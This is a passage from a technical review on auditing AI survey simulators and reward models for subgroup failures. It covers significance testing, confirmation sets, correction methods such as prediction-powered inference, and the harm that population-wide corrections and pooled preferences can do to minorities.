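The most developed statistical treatment comes from Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. They separate two things an auditor may want to do, which are to flag groups where a model does badly and to certify groups where it does well enough. They define a group's disparity as its average error (or any other score) minus a target, such as the average for everyone:

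$$\epsilon(G) = \mathbb{E}[L \mid G] - \theta$$

The test for flagging a group is whether $\epsilon(G)$ exceeds a tolerance rather than zero, because in a very large survey a gap of half a point can be statistically significant but too small to matter. The tolerance plays the same role as the margin $\delta$ in the definition of a slice.

They demonstrated flagging on COMPAS, an algorithm that rates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. They divided 6,781 people into 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age, and flagged groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above average. The expected share of flags that were false was at most 10%. This guarantee holds in large samples, for yes/no outcomes or for groups that don't overlap.

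Certification needs a stronger guarantee, because wrongly declaring a group safe usually does more harm than a false flag. Cherian and Candès therefore compute bounds that hold for all groups together. They redraw the respondents with replacement many times, and in each redraw find the largest amount, after scaling for group size, by which any group's disparity exceeds its original estimate. The 95th percentile of these amounts is $t^*$, and the lower bound for each group is

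$$\hat{\epsilon}(G) - t^*\,\frac{\hat{s}(G)}{P(G)^2}$$

where $P(G)$ is the group's share of the sample and $\hat{s}(G)$ is the scaling factor. An upper bound works the same way.

In large samples, there is a 95% chance that all of these bounds are correct. An auditor can therefore look through all the groups, pick the worst and still trust its lower bound, without setting aside separate data to confirm it. In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès bounded the performance of a prediction method on 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input at once. The method's intervals were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. With 4,000 cases, they could say with 95% confidence that the intervals contained it at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1, on a scale from 0 to 5.

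The bounds are much less useful for tiny groups. The auditor chooses a minimum share for a group (1% in Cherian and Candès's example). With the settings they recommend, halving a group above that share makes its margin of error about 1.4 times as wide, as in an ordinary survey, but halving a group below it makes the margin four times as wide.

### Spending an error budget

Slice Finder lets users keep exploring, so nobody knows in advance how many tests it will run. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both need that number. Chung and colleagues therefore used alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error rate $\alpha$ as a budget. Each test spends part of the budget, and each discovery adds some back. If $V$ is the number of false discoveries and $R$ the number of all discoveries, the method guarantees that

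$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(V)}{\mathbb{E}(R)} \le \alpha$$

This is a ratio of two averages, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the average of the ratio.

Slice Finder tests broad slices before narrow ones and assumes that most real failures will therefore come early, so it uses its whole budget on each test. A test that finds no significant failure leaves little or nothing for later slices. In experiments on the income data, this approach identified problem slices slightly more accurately than the two standard corrections.

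The guarantee assumes that the data used in a test were not also used to decide whether to run it. Slice Finder breaks this assumption, because it tests only slices whose effect size exceeds the threshold and computes both the effect size and the p-value from the same people. On the invented survey, about 85 of the 77,520 four-attribute slices should exceed an effect size of 0.4 by chance. A slice of typical size (62 people) with an effect that large has a p-value of about 0.001 or less. Slice Finder would therefore accept nearly every slice it tested, up to the number the user asked for, and all of these findings would be false. An analyst could restore the guarantee by measuring effect sizes in the discovery set and running the tests in the confirmation set.

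### New respondents or new questions

A pollster who uses a simulator for the same approval question every month only needs to know whether it fails a group on that question, so testing the finding on new respondents is enough. A company that plans to use the simulator on future surveys also needs to test the finding on new questions, because the original questions are only a sample of those it will ask.

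Suppose a simulator is on average no worse for rural churchgoers than for other people, but the gap between the two varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaged over ten questions, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.032, so a gap of 0.06 on those ten is quite possible. New respondents answering the same questions would confirm it, because it is real for those questions. Ten new questions would probably show a much smaller gap or none. Searching many groups makes such a chance finding more likely, because the search favors the group for which the simulator happened to do worst on the survey's questions.

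The same reasoning applies to a slice of questions. Confirming a failure on the two questions about China in the Taiwanese survey would require testing the simulator on other questions about China. A bad block, where the simulator fails for certain people on certain questions, needs a test with both new people and new questions. For latent groups, the questions used to assign people to groups must also be separate from those used to score the simulator.

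With any test, all of one person's answers should go into the same set if the aim is to confirm that the simulator fails for a group of people. Some people are consistently hard to predict. If Ann is one of them and her answers are split between the discovery and confirmation sets, she will raise her slice's error in both. Suppose half the variance in people's error scores in the invented survey is stable and half changes from question to question. A three-attribute slice with a chance gap of 0.10 would then show a gap of about 0.05 on its members' other answers. That looks like partial confirmation, but the slice just happens to contain some unusually unpredictable people, and a new sample would show no gap.

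This also limits what a second survey from the same panel can show. Panel members answer many surveys, so a later wave may ask new questions of mostly the same people. Analysts should keep each member on the same side of the split across all waves.

### How many people a confirmation needs

To confirm a gap of $\delta$ with a one-sided 5% test, and to have an 80% chance of succeeding if the gap is real, a confirmation set needs about

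$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times \sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

members of the slice. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual errors, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal values for 5% and 80%. (The formula ignores uncertainty about everyone else's average, which is small when the slice is small.) With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the answer is 56 people. If the slice makes up 3% of the population, finding 56 of them takes nearly 1,900 respondents, in addition to those in the discovery set.

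The cost rises quickly from there:

| Confirmation test | Slice members | Respondents, if the slice is 3% of people |
|---|---|---|
| One slice, gap of 0.10 | 56 | 1,900 |
| Ten slices with Bonferroni, gap of 0.10 | 106 | 3,500 |
| One slice, gap of 0.05 | 223 | 7,400 |

This formula should use the gap the analyst expects in new people, after shrinkage. If the gap was 0.10 in the search but is really 0.05, a test with 56 members has only about a 35% chance of confirming that the gap exists. Failing to confirm it would therefore be weak evidence that the simulator works well for the group.

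Collecting more answers from the same people helps less than it seems to. Fifty people who each answer 20 questions provide 1,000 errors, but if the errors of the same person have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{50 \times 20}{1 + 19 \times 0.2} \approx 208$$

independent ones. A cheaper approach is to screen people with a few short questions and give the full survey only to members of the slice and a comparison group. This is easy if the rule uses age and churchgoing, and harder if membership depends on a long list of earlier opinions.

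### Letting prior knowledge choose the groups

Testing fewer groups makes each test easier to pass. In the invented survey, a slice of 125 people must have a gap of about 0.11 to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 9,120 three-attribute slices. If the analyst had written down 20 plausible slices beforehand and tested only those, a gap of 0.07 would be enough.

*Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to list the groups to test. Its system, SMART, prompts GPT-4 with the column names and a description of the task to suggest where the model under test is likely to fail. SMART then turns each suggestion into a rule and checks it against the data. In a medical example, GPT-4 suggested that a classifier would do worse for elderly patients and for those with several other illnesses. Accuracy for patients aged 72 or over differed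 from the average by 19 points, so SMART kept that group. The difference for patients with several illnesses was less than 3 points, so SMART dropped that group.

To measure false positives, Rauba and colleagues generated data in which loan defaults were random, along with variables such as favorite color, annual rainfall and number of runs. Any slice reported from these data would be a false positive. Over 50 repetitions of each of three versions, SMART reported no slices. Four of the five conventional searches reported 20 every time, the most the experiment allowed, and the fifth reported one. They also added meaningless columns to five real datasets. The conventional searches often included these columns in their slices, and more often as the number of columns grew, while SMART consistently avoided them.

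The zero on random data is limited evidence that SMART can reject chance findings. SMART can first ask the language model whether any relationship is plausible, and it apparently stopped at that step because there is no reason to expect favorite color to explain loan defaults. If the random columns had been called "income" and "age", it would have had to rely on its statistical test. The comparison also counts every slice the conventional searches returned, without using a confirmation set to remove the spurious ones.

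The results on real data are better evidence. On prostate cancer records, SMART's top slice had an accuracy gap of 37 points on unseen patients, compared with 26 for the best conventional search. Without the check against data, GPT-4's suggestions gave a gap of only 17 points, so prior knowledge alone did worse than several of the searches. The check is also partly a search. When GPT-4 suggests "older patients", SMART looks for the age cut-off that gives the largest difference in accuracy, so even a short list of suggestions can involve many comparisons. Only a test on separate data, such as the unseen patients here, accounts for them.

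The main objection is that this brings back the analyst's assumptions, which automated discovery was supposed to avoid. A table of errors misses groups that nobody thought to include, and a language model will mostly suggest groups that people already write about. The problem is worse for simulators, because the model suggesting groups may make the same errors about people as the simulator. For example, a model that exaggerates how closely people follow their party seems unlikely to suggest testing the simulator on people who disagree with theirs.

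Rauba and colleagues reply that testing against the data will eliminate wrong suggestions. They checked this by replacing some of a classifier's predictions for either a white or a Black minority with random ones. SMART identified the right group as the worst about 78% of the time in both cases when 1% were replaced, and 98% of the time when 5% were replaced. This is good evidence that GPT-4's prejudices did not determine which group SMART identified. But it doesn't resolve the worry about omissions, because both groups were obvious candidates and SMART can only test groups that have been suggested. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that SMART cannot guarantee the absence of bias, and suggest that experts read its reports to look for missing groups.

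An analyst could combine the two approaches by using part of the permitted error rate, say 2.5%, for a short list of groups written in advance and the rest for an open search with a confirmation set. Familiar groups would then get a sensitive test, and the search could still find unfamiliar ones.

### When the cluster fails but its name does not

A statistical test can confirm that the group picked out by a rule has high error, but people act on a description of that group. For clusters of text or images, someone has to look at the cases and describe what they have in common, and that description can be wrong even if the cluster's high error is real.

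Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people get it right. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, and trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photographs. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and from PlaneSpot, another error-aware clustering method. As a baseline, they also made four sets per object by randomly picking photographs in which the model had missed that object.

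Each student saw 12 of these 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, the student looked at 20 of its photographs, described the group on which the model seemed to fail, and marked the photographs that fit the description. Three students described each set, giving 180 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the model missed the object at least 20 percentage points more often in these photographs than in typical photographs of it. They found enough matching photographs to judge 136 of the descriptions:

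| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. Domino helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong, as were half of those based on PlaneSpot's. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the matching photographs seem to have come from the collection the algorithms had searched, and so could include some of the errors that formed the slices.

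The students could not tell whether a description was correct from how many photographs matched it. On average, they marked about 13 of the 20 photographs as matching in the two algorithms' slices, compared with 9 among the random mistakes, and they found the algorithms' slices easier to describe. But the number of matching photographs was almost uncorrelated with whether the description was correct (0.06). Even when at least 15 photographs matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for all the algorithms' slices.

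The three students also disagreed with one another. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one they described as broccoli on pizza. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the slices.

A coherent cluster can have a misleading name because the algorithm favors cases with errors. Suppose 300 people mention hospitals in a survey, and the simulator is wrong about 60 of them, the same 20% error rate it has for everyone else. An error-aware method might form a cluster from 40 of those mistakes and 10 correct predictions. Everyone in the cluster mentions hospitals, so the name "people who mention hospitals" fits. But the cluster's 80% error rate comes from an unrepresentative sample of those people, and the simulator is no worse than usual for the whole group. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this follows naturally from designing algorithms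 to return cases with high error.

As with the cluster named "car interiors", the analyst should measure the error for everyone who fits the name, but this time in the confirmation set. The analyst should decide who fits without looking at the simulator's errors. In the hospital example, this would give an error of 20% and expose the mistake. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* introduces SemSlicer, a tool that makes finding matching cases practical by having a language model decide which ones fit a description.

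The language model's mistakes in selecting a group's members will make real failures look smaller. If a group has an error of 50%, everyone else has 15%, and only 70% of the people the model selects really belong, the measured error will be about 40%. Checking a sample of the selections by hand shows how much to allow for this. People describe the same cluster differently, so it also helps to ask several of them and test every description. Each description counts as a separate test, so three descriptions for each of ten clusters require a correction for 30 tests, not 10.

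## What to do with a group once it is confirmed

Once an analyst has confirmed on new respondents that a simulator fails for a group, they can correct the simulator for that group or stop using it there. The right choice depends on the source of the error and on what human data the analyst has.

### The wrong people or the wrong answers

A simulated panel can contain the wrong mix of people, or it can give the wrong answers for the right people. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto split the error in a panel's average into these two parts. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the real population and $v_g$ of the panel, and its real and simulated averages are $y_g$ and $\hat{y}_g$. The panel's average minus the real one is then

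$$\sum_g (v_g - w_g)\, y_g + \sum_g v_g\, (\hat{y}_g - y_g)$$

The first sum is the error from the mix, and the second is the error from the answers. Take an invented company that wants to know how many of its customers would buy a new product:

| Customers | Real share | Share of panel | Would really buy | Simulated as buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and urban | 30% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 70% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

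The panel predicts that 44% will buy, but the true figure is 29%. Of the 15 points of error, 9 come from the panel's mix of customers and 6 from the simulator's answers. Reweighting the panel to the real shares lowers the prediction to 32%. The last 3 points of error remain because the simulator still overstates how many young urban customers would buy.

A slice search that compares each simulated answer with the same person's real one finds only wrong answers, so the analyst has to check the mix of simulated people separately. The mix matters most when someone reuses a general panel for a narrower purpose. Tigre and Souto examined simulated copies of 2016 respondents to the American National Election Studies, made with the language model Falcon-40B. Across the whole sample, wrong answers accounted for about 97% of the error in ratings of the two parties, as expected when simulated people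 have the real people's profiles. When the target was young Democrats alone, the wrong mix accounted for 35% of the error.

### Trusting, correcting or abandoning a panel

Tigre and Souto recommend deciding separately for each group whether to trust the panel, correct it or abandon it. Each decision requires different data:

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Abandon | One serious warning sign, such as a panel with almost nobody like the target group, or different models that disagree about which groups score highest |
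| Trust | Adequate overlap with the target population, and human answers showing that the simulated ones track them in every group that matters |
| Correct | Such human answers, plus a list of everyone invited to the survey, with their traits, their simulated answers and whether they replied |

An analyst can check for the two warning signs in the table without any human answers, and so can reject a panel before paying for a survey. The analyst still needs human answers to justify trusting a panel.

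Tigre and Souto measure how well simulated answers track real ones with the calibration slope, the average rise in the real answers when the simulated ones rise by one point. They treat slopes between 0.5 and 1.5 as acceptable. In their worked example, a company trusts the simulation of young urban women, whose slope is 1.12, but abandons the simulation of rural women over 55, whose slope is 0.48, and relies on its survey of real customers instead. These cut-offs are unvalidated defaults, and the paper is inconsistent about whether a slope outside the range calls for correction or abandonment. The slope also misses constant errors. A simulator that is ten points too high for every member of a group has a slope of exactly 1, so the analyst should check the mean residual too.

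Correction requires a list of everyone invited because those who reply may differ from those who don't. The method predicts an answer for each invited person, then adjusts the average using the respondents' prediction errors, with more weight on the kinds of people who rarely reply. Tigre and Souto tested it by hiding some of the answers in existing surveys. When the chance of replying depended only on what they knew about each person, the corrected party ratings were within 0.03 points of the truth on a 100-point scale. When it depended on the hidden answer, the ratings were off by more than 5 points, and almost none of the 95% intervals contained the true average. This is a risk for groups defined by opinion, since people who distrust institutions, for example, may also avoid surveys.

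### Correcting an average with a small human sample

If the human sample is random and nearly everyone in it replies, a simpler correction will do. In prediction-powered inference, the analyst simulates a large number of people, asks a small random sample the real question, and uses the simulator's average error in that sample to correct the simulated average. Survey statisticians were combining human samples with model predictions by the early 1980s, as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* notes. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the corrected average as

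$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(y_j - \lambda \hat{y}_j\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of people with only simulated answers and $n$ the number with human ones. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which ignores the simulator, to 1, which uses it fully. The simulator's bias cancels because the simulated answers have the same expected average in both sets of people, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains. Both sets must therefore represent the same population. The method corrects wrong answers and does nothing about a wrong mix.

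Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction on three questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with 100 human answers to each. Without correction, their four ways of simulating people had average errors of 35% to 86% of the true value. Correction reduced these to between 3% and 5%. The best values of $\lambda$ averaged only 0.05 to 0.30, so most of the improvement came from the human answers. On average, adding the simulator made 100 human answers about as informative as 101 to 107.

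Correction can also make a good simulator worse. In the Korean survey behind *Beyond the Mean*, people rated the accuracy of false claims about COVID-19 at 2.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. A correction based on 74 people improved one simulator's average from 1.77 to 2.12 but worsened another's from 2.01 to 2.12. The second simulator was already nearly right, and the correction added sampling error because the 74 people were not perfectly typical. A third simulator, fine-tuned on the same 74 people, moved only from 1.57 to 1.58. A simulator that has memorized its training answers shows little error on them, so those answers can't show how much correction it needs. Human answers used for fine-tuning therefore can't be reused for correction. With 1,000 human answers to divide between the two, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

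### How correcting the total can harm a group

A correction fitted to the whole population moves every group by the same amount. Suppose a simulator overstates support for a policy by 10 points among 80% of people and is right about the other 20%. The average error is 8 points, so the correction lowers everyone by 8. The majority's error falls to 2 points, but the simulator now understates the minority's support by 8 points. In general, if the overall residual is $\bar{r}$ and a group's residual is $r_g$, the correction changes the group's residual to $r_g - \bar{r}$. When $\bar{r}$ is positive, the correction increases the size of the error for any group with $r_g < \bar{r}/2$.

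Krsteski and colleagues observed such harm when they used 100 human answers to correct a fine-tuned simulator's estimates of how many calories Americans eat in a day. Of the seven groups they compared, women were the only one whose error rose, from 4.62% to 7.32%. The error fell from 13.86% to 8.72% for men and from 7.93% to 4.38% for non-Hispanic White respondents. The results for women and men probably differed because the simulator had erred in opposite directions for the two sexes, but the published figures give only the size of each error, not its direction.

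The 58.5% increase in women's error is only 2.7 percentage points, and their error was still smaller than men's after the correction. The result comes from one question and one simulator, so it shows that a population-wide correction can harm a group but is little evidence of how often that happens.

The obvious remedy is to estimate a separate correction for the failing group, using human answers from its members. The answers should come from the confirmation set, since the gap in the discovery set is probably inflated. Precision is the difficulty. In the earlier example, confirming a gap of 0.10 took 56 members of the slice. With individual errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin on those members' average error is

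$$1.96 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{56}} \approx 0.08$$

A sample just large enough to confirm that a group fails is therefore too small to correct it precisely.

### Repairing individual predictions

Prediction-powered inference changes an average and leaves each simulated answer as it was. To change the answers themselves, an analyst can use the kind of auditor that Kim and colleagues train to predict residuals. Their repair procedure lowers predictions where the auditor expects them to be too high and raises them where it expects them to be too low. It then trains a new auditor on the remaining errors and repeats until the auditor can no longer predict them. Each round updates the prediction for a person with attributes $x$ by

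$$f_{t+1}(x) \propto e^{-\eta h_t(x)} f_t(x)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the auditor's output and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each round should use new human answers, or the repair will start fitting noise.

On the classifier that guesses gender from photographs, five rounds with 855 photographs cut the error for dark-skinned women from 39.8% to 12.5%. On a larger collection of photographs, the error for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, but the error for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on such harm. For any group that the auditor can test directly, the error after repair is at most

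$$3 \times \text{original error} + 4\beta$$

where $\beta$ is at least the audit's tolerance $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the population. They consider this bound very pessimistic. For small groups it can be useless, since a tolerance of 0.01 and a group of 3% give a limit above 100%. The experiments used ordinary classifiers, so repairing a simulator of human judgment this way is an adaptation.

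The repair can use only what the analyst knows about a person at the time of the prediction. In the two-camp example, a perfect repair from demographics would correct only the percentages, because demographics don't show which camp a person is in. A pollster can add questions that reveal each person's camp, but a company that simulates customers it has never contacted can't.

### When a reward model pools everyone's preferences

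Reward models usually learn from comparisons made by many people, with no record of who chose what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for such missing information, which includes anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the model. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students.

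Suppose that 80% of users value other content 1 point more than information about the grant, and 20% value the grant information 10 points more. The grant information is worth more on average, by

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

points. But other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and a comparison doesn't record how much anyone cared. The reward model therefore scores the grant information lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count,

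$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons with $b$ that $a$ wins. The model also learns the same scores whether a fifth of users always want the grant information or every user picks it a fifth of the time, so it can't tell a minority from noise.

One proposal is to predict a range of scores for each response, since a wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects people's choices. On a dataset where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, these ranges revealed the conflict between the two. The method doesn't identify whose preferences differ, so an auditor would still need to search for the group.

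*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a minority can lose. The table shows the percentage of choices that reward models predicted correctly for majority and minority preference groups in two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP.

| Training | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
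| Reweighted comparisons | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The 31.5% is worse than guessing. The pooled model usually picked the response that the minority had rejected, as one would expect if it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to everyone. Personalizing a model doesn't necessarily help, since two of the three existing personalized methods Zhao and colleagues tested did about as badly for the minority as pooling, or worse.

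PAFO trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the gaps between their scores. Training requires each user's group label, but afterwards the model uses only the user's identity and past choices. Reweighting achieved most of the same improvement. For a latent group, a developer would first have to infer which training users belong to it, for example from their earlier choices, and mistakes in those labels would weaken the repair.

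*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such losses add up. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that matches none of those tastes.

### Optimizing against a flawed simulator

Validating a reward model on existing responses can miss errors that become important when a developer trains a chatbot on its scores. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's responses are flippant. One group of users hates this, but the reward model scores flippant responses above all others. Validation within that group would hardly register a problem on so few responses. The developer then has the chatbot write several responses to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. With $n$ responses, the chance that the chosen one is flippant is

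$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 18% for 10 responses and 87% for 100. The reward model hasn't changed and the validation was accurate, but the group now gets mostly responses it hates. Choosing by score favors responses that the simulator overrates, much as a search for failing groups favors groups that had bad luck. Training the chatbot to earn higher scores pushes it in the same direction.

Optimization can also remove a minority's preferred response. If other content beats the grant information in 80% of comparisons, a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring response will never mention the grant.

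Lower accuracy for minorities has been measured on the two benchmarks, but the argument presented so far for an effect on a trained chatbot rests on a theorem about idealized training, a hypothetical story about college admissions and the arithmetic above. The table from Zhao and colleagues covers reward models and doesn't show how far a chatbot trained on one would drift. The argument is strong enough to justify the fairly cheap precaution of having members of the group rate new responses after training. Tigre and Souto give similar advice for survey panels, saying that a validation result holds only for the kind of question, model version, prompt, population and time that the analyst tested.

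### Stereotyping and profiling

Reporting that a group is hard to simulate may encourage readers to think its members are strange or irrational. One reply is that the error is a fact about the simulator. Pew's and Verasight's simulators erred in opposite directions about Republicans, so being Republican can't by itself explain the error. A statement like "This model overstated Republicans' approval of Trump by 16 points" is also much harder to misuse than "Republicans are hard to simulate".

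Not reporting the group can also do harm. *Beyond the Mean* cites research finding that language models told to answer as members of minority groups misrepresent them and make them seem more alike than they are. If nobody reports such an error, people who rely on the simulation will keep using the stereotype it contains.

The worry about profiling is harder to answer. Correcting a group's average doesn't require labeling anyone outside the survey, but correcting predictions for new people may require inferring their religion, politics or health from other things they have said. A company could use the same inferences to target or exclude them. Leaving sensitive labels out of the data protects people only partly, because other data can reveal the same information, as the photographs did for Kim and colleagues. Krsteski and colleagues add that survey answers are often sensitive, and that respondents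 should keep meaningful control over their answers when commercial language models process them.

These risks are a reason to infer no more about individuals than the purpose requires. A pollster who needs only percentages can correct the group's average and then delete the record of who belonged to it. If inferring membership could hurt people, the analyst can stop simulating the group and instead survey volunteers who identify themselves as members.
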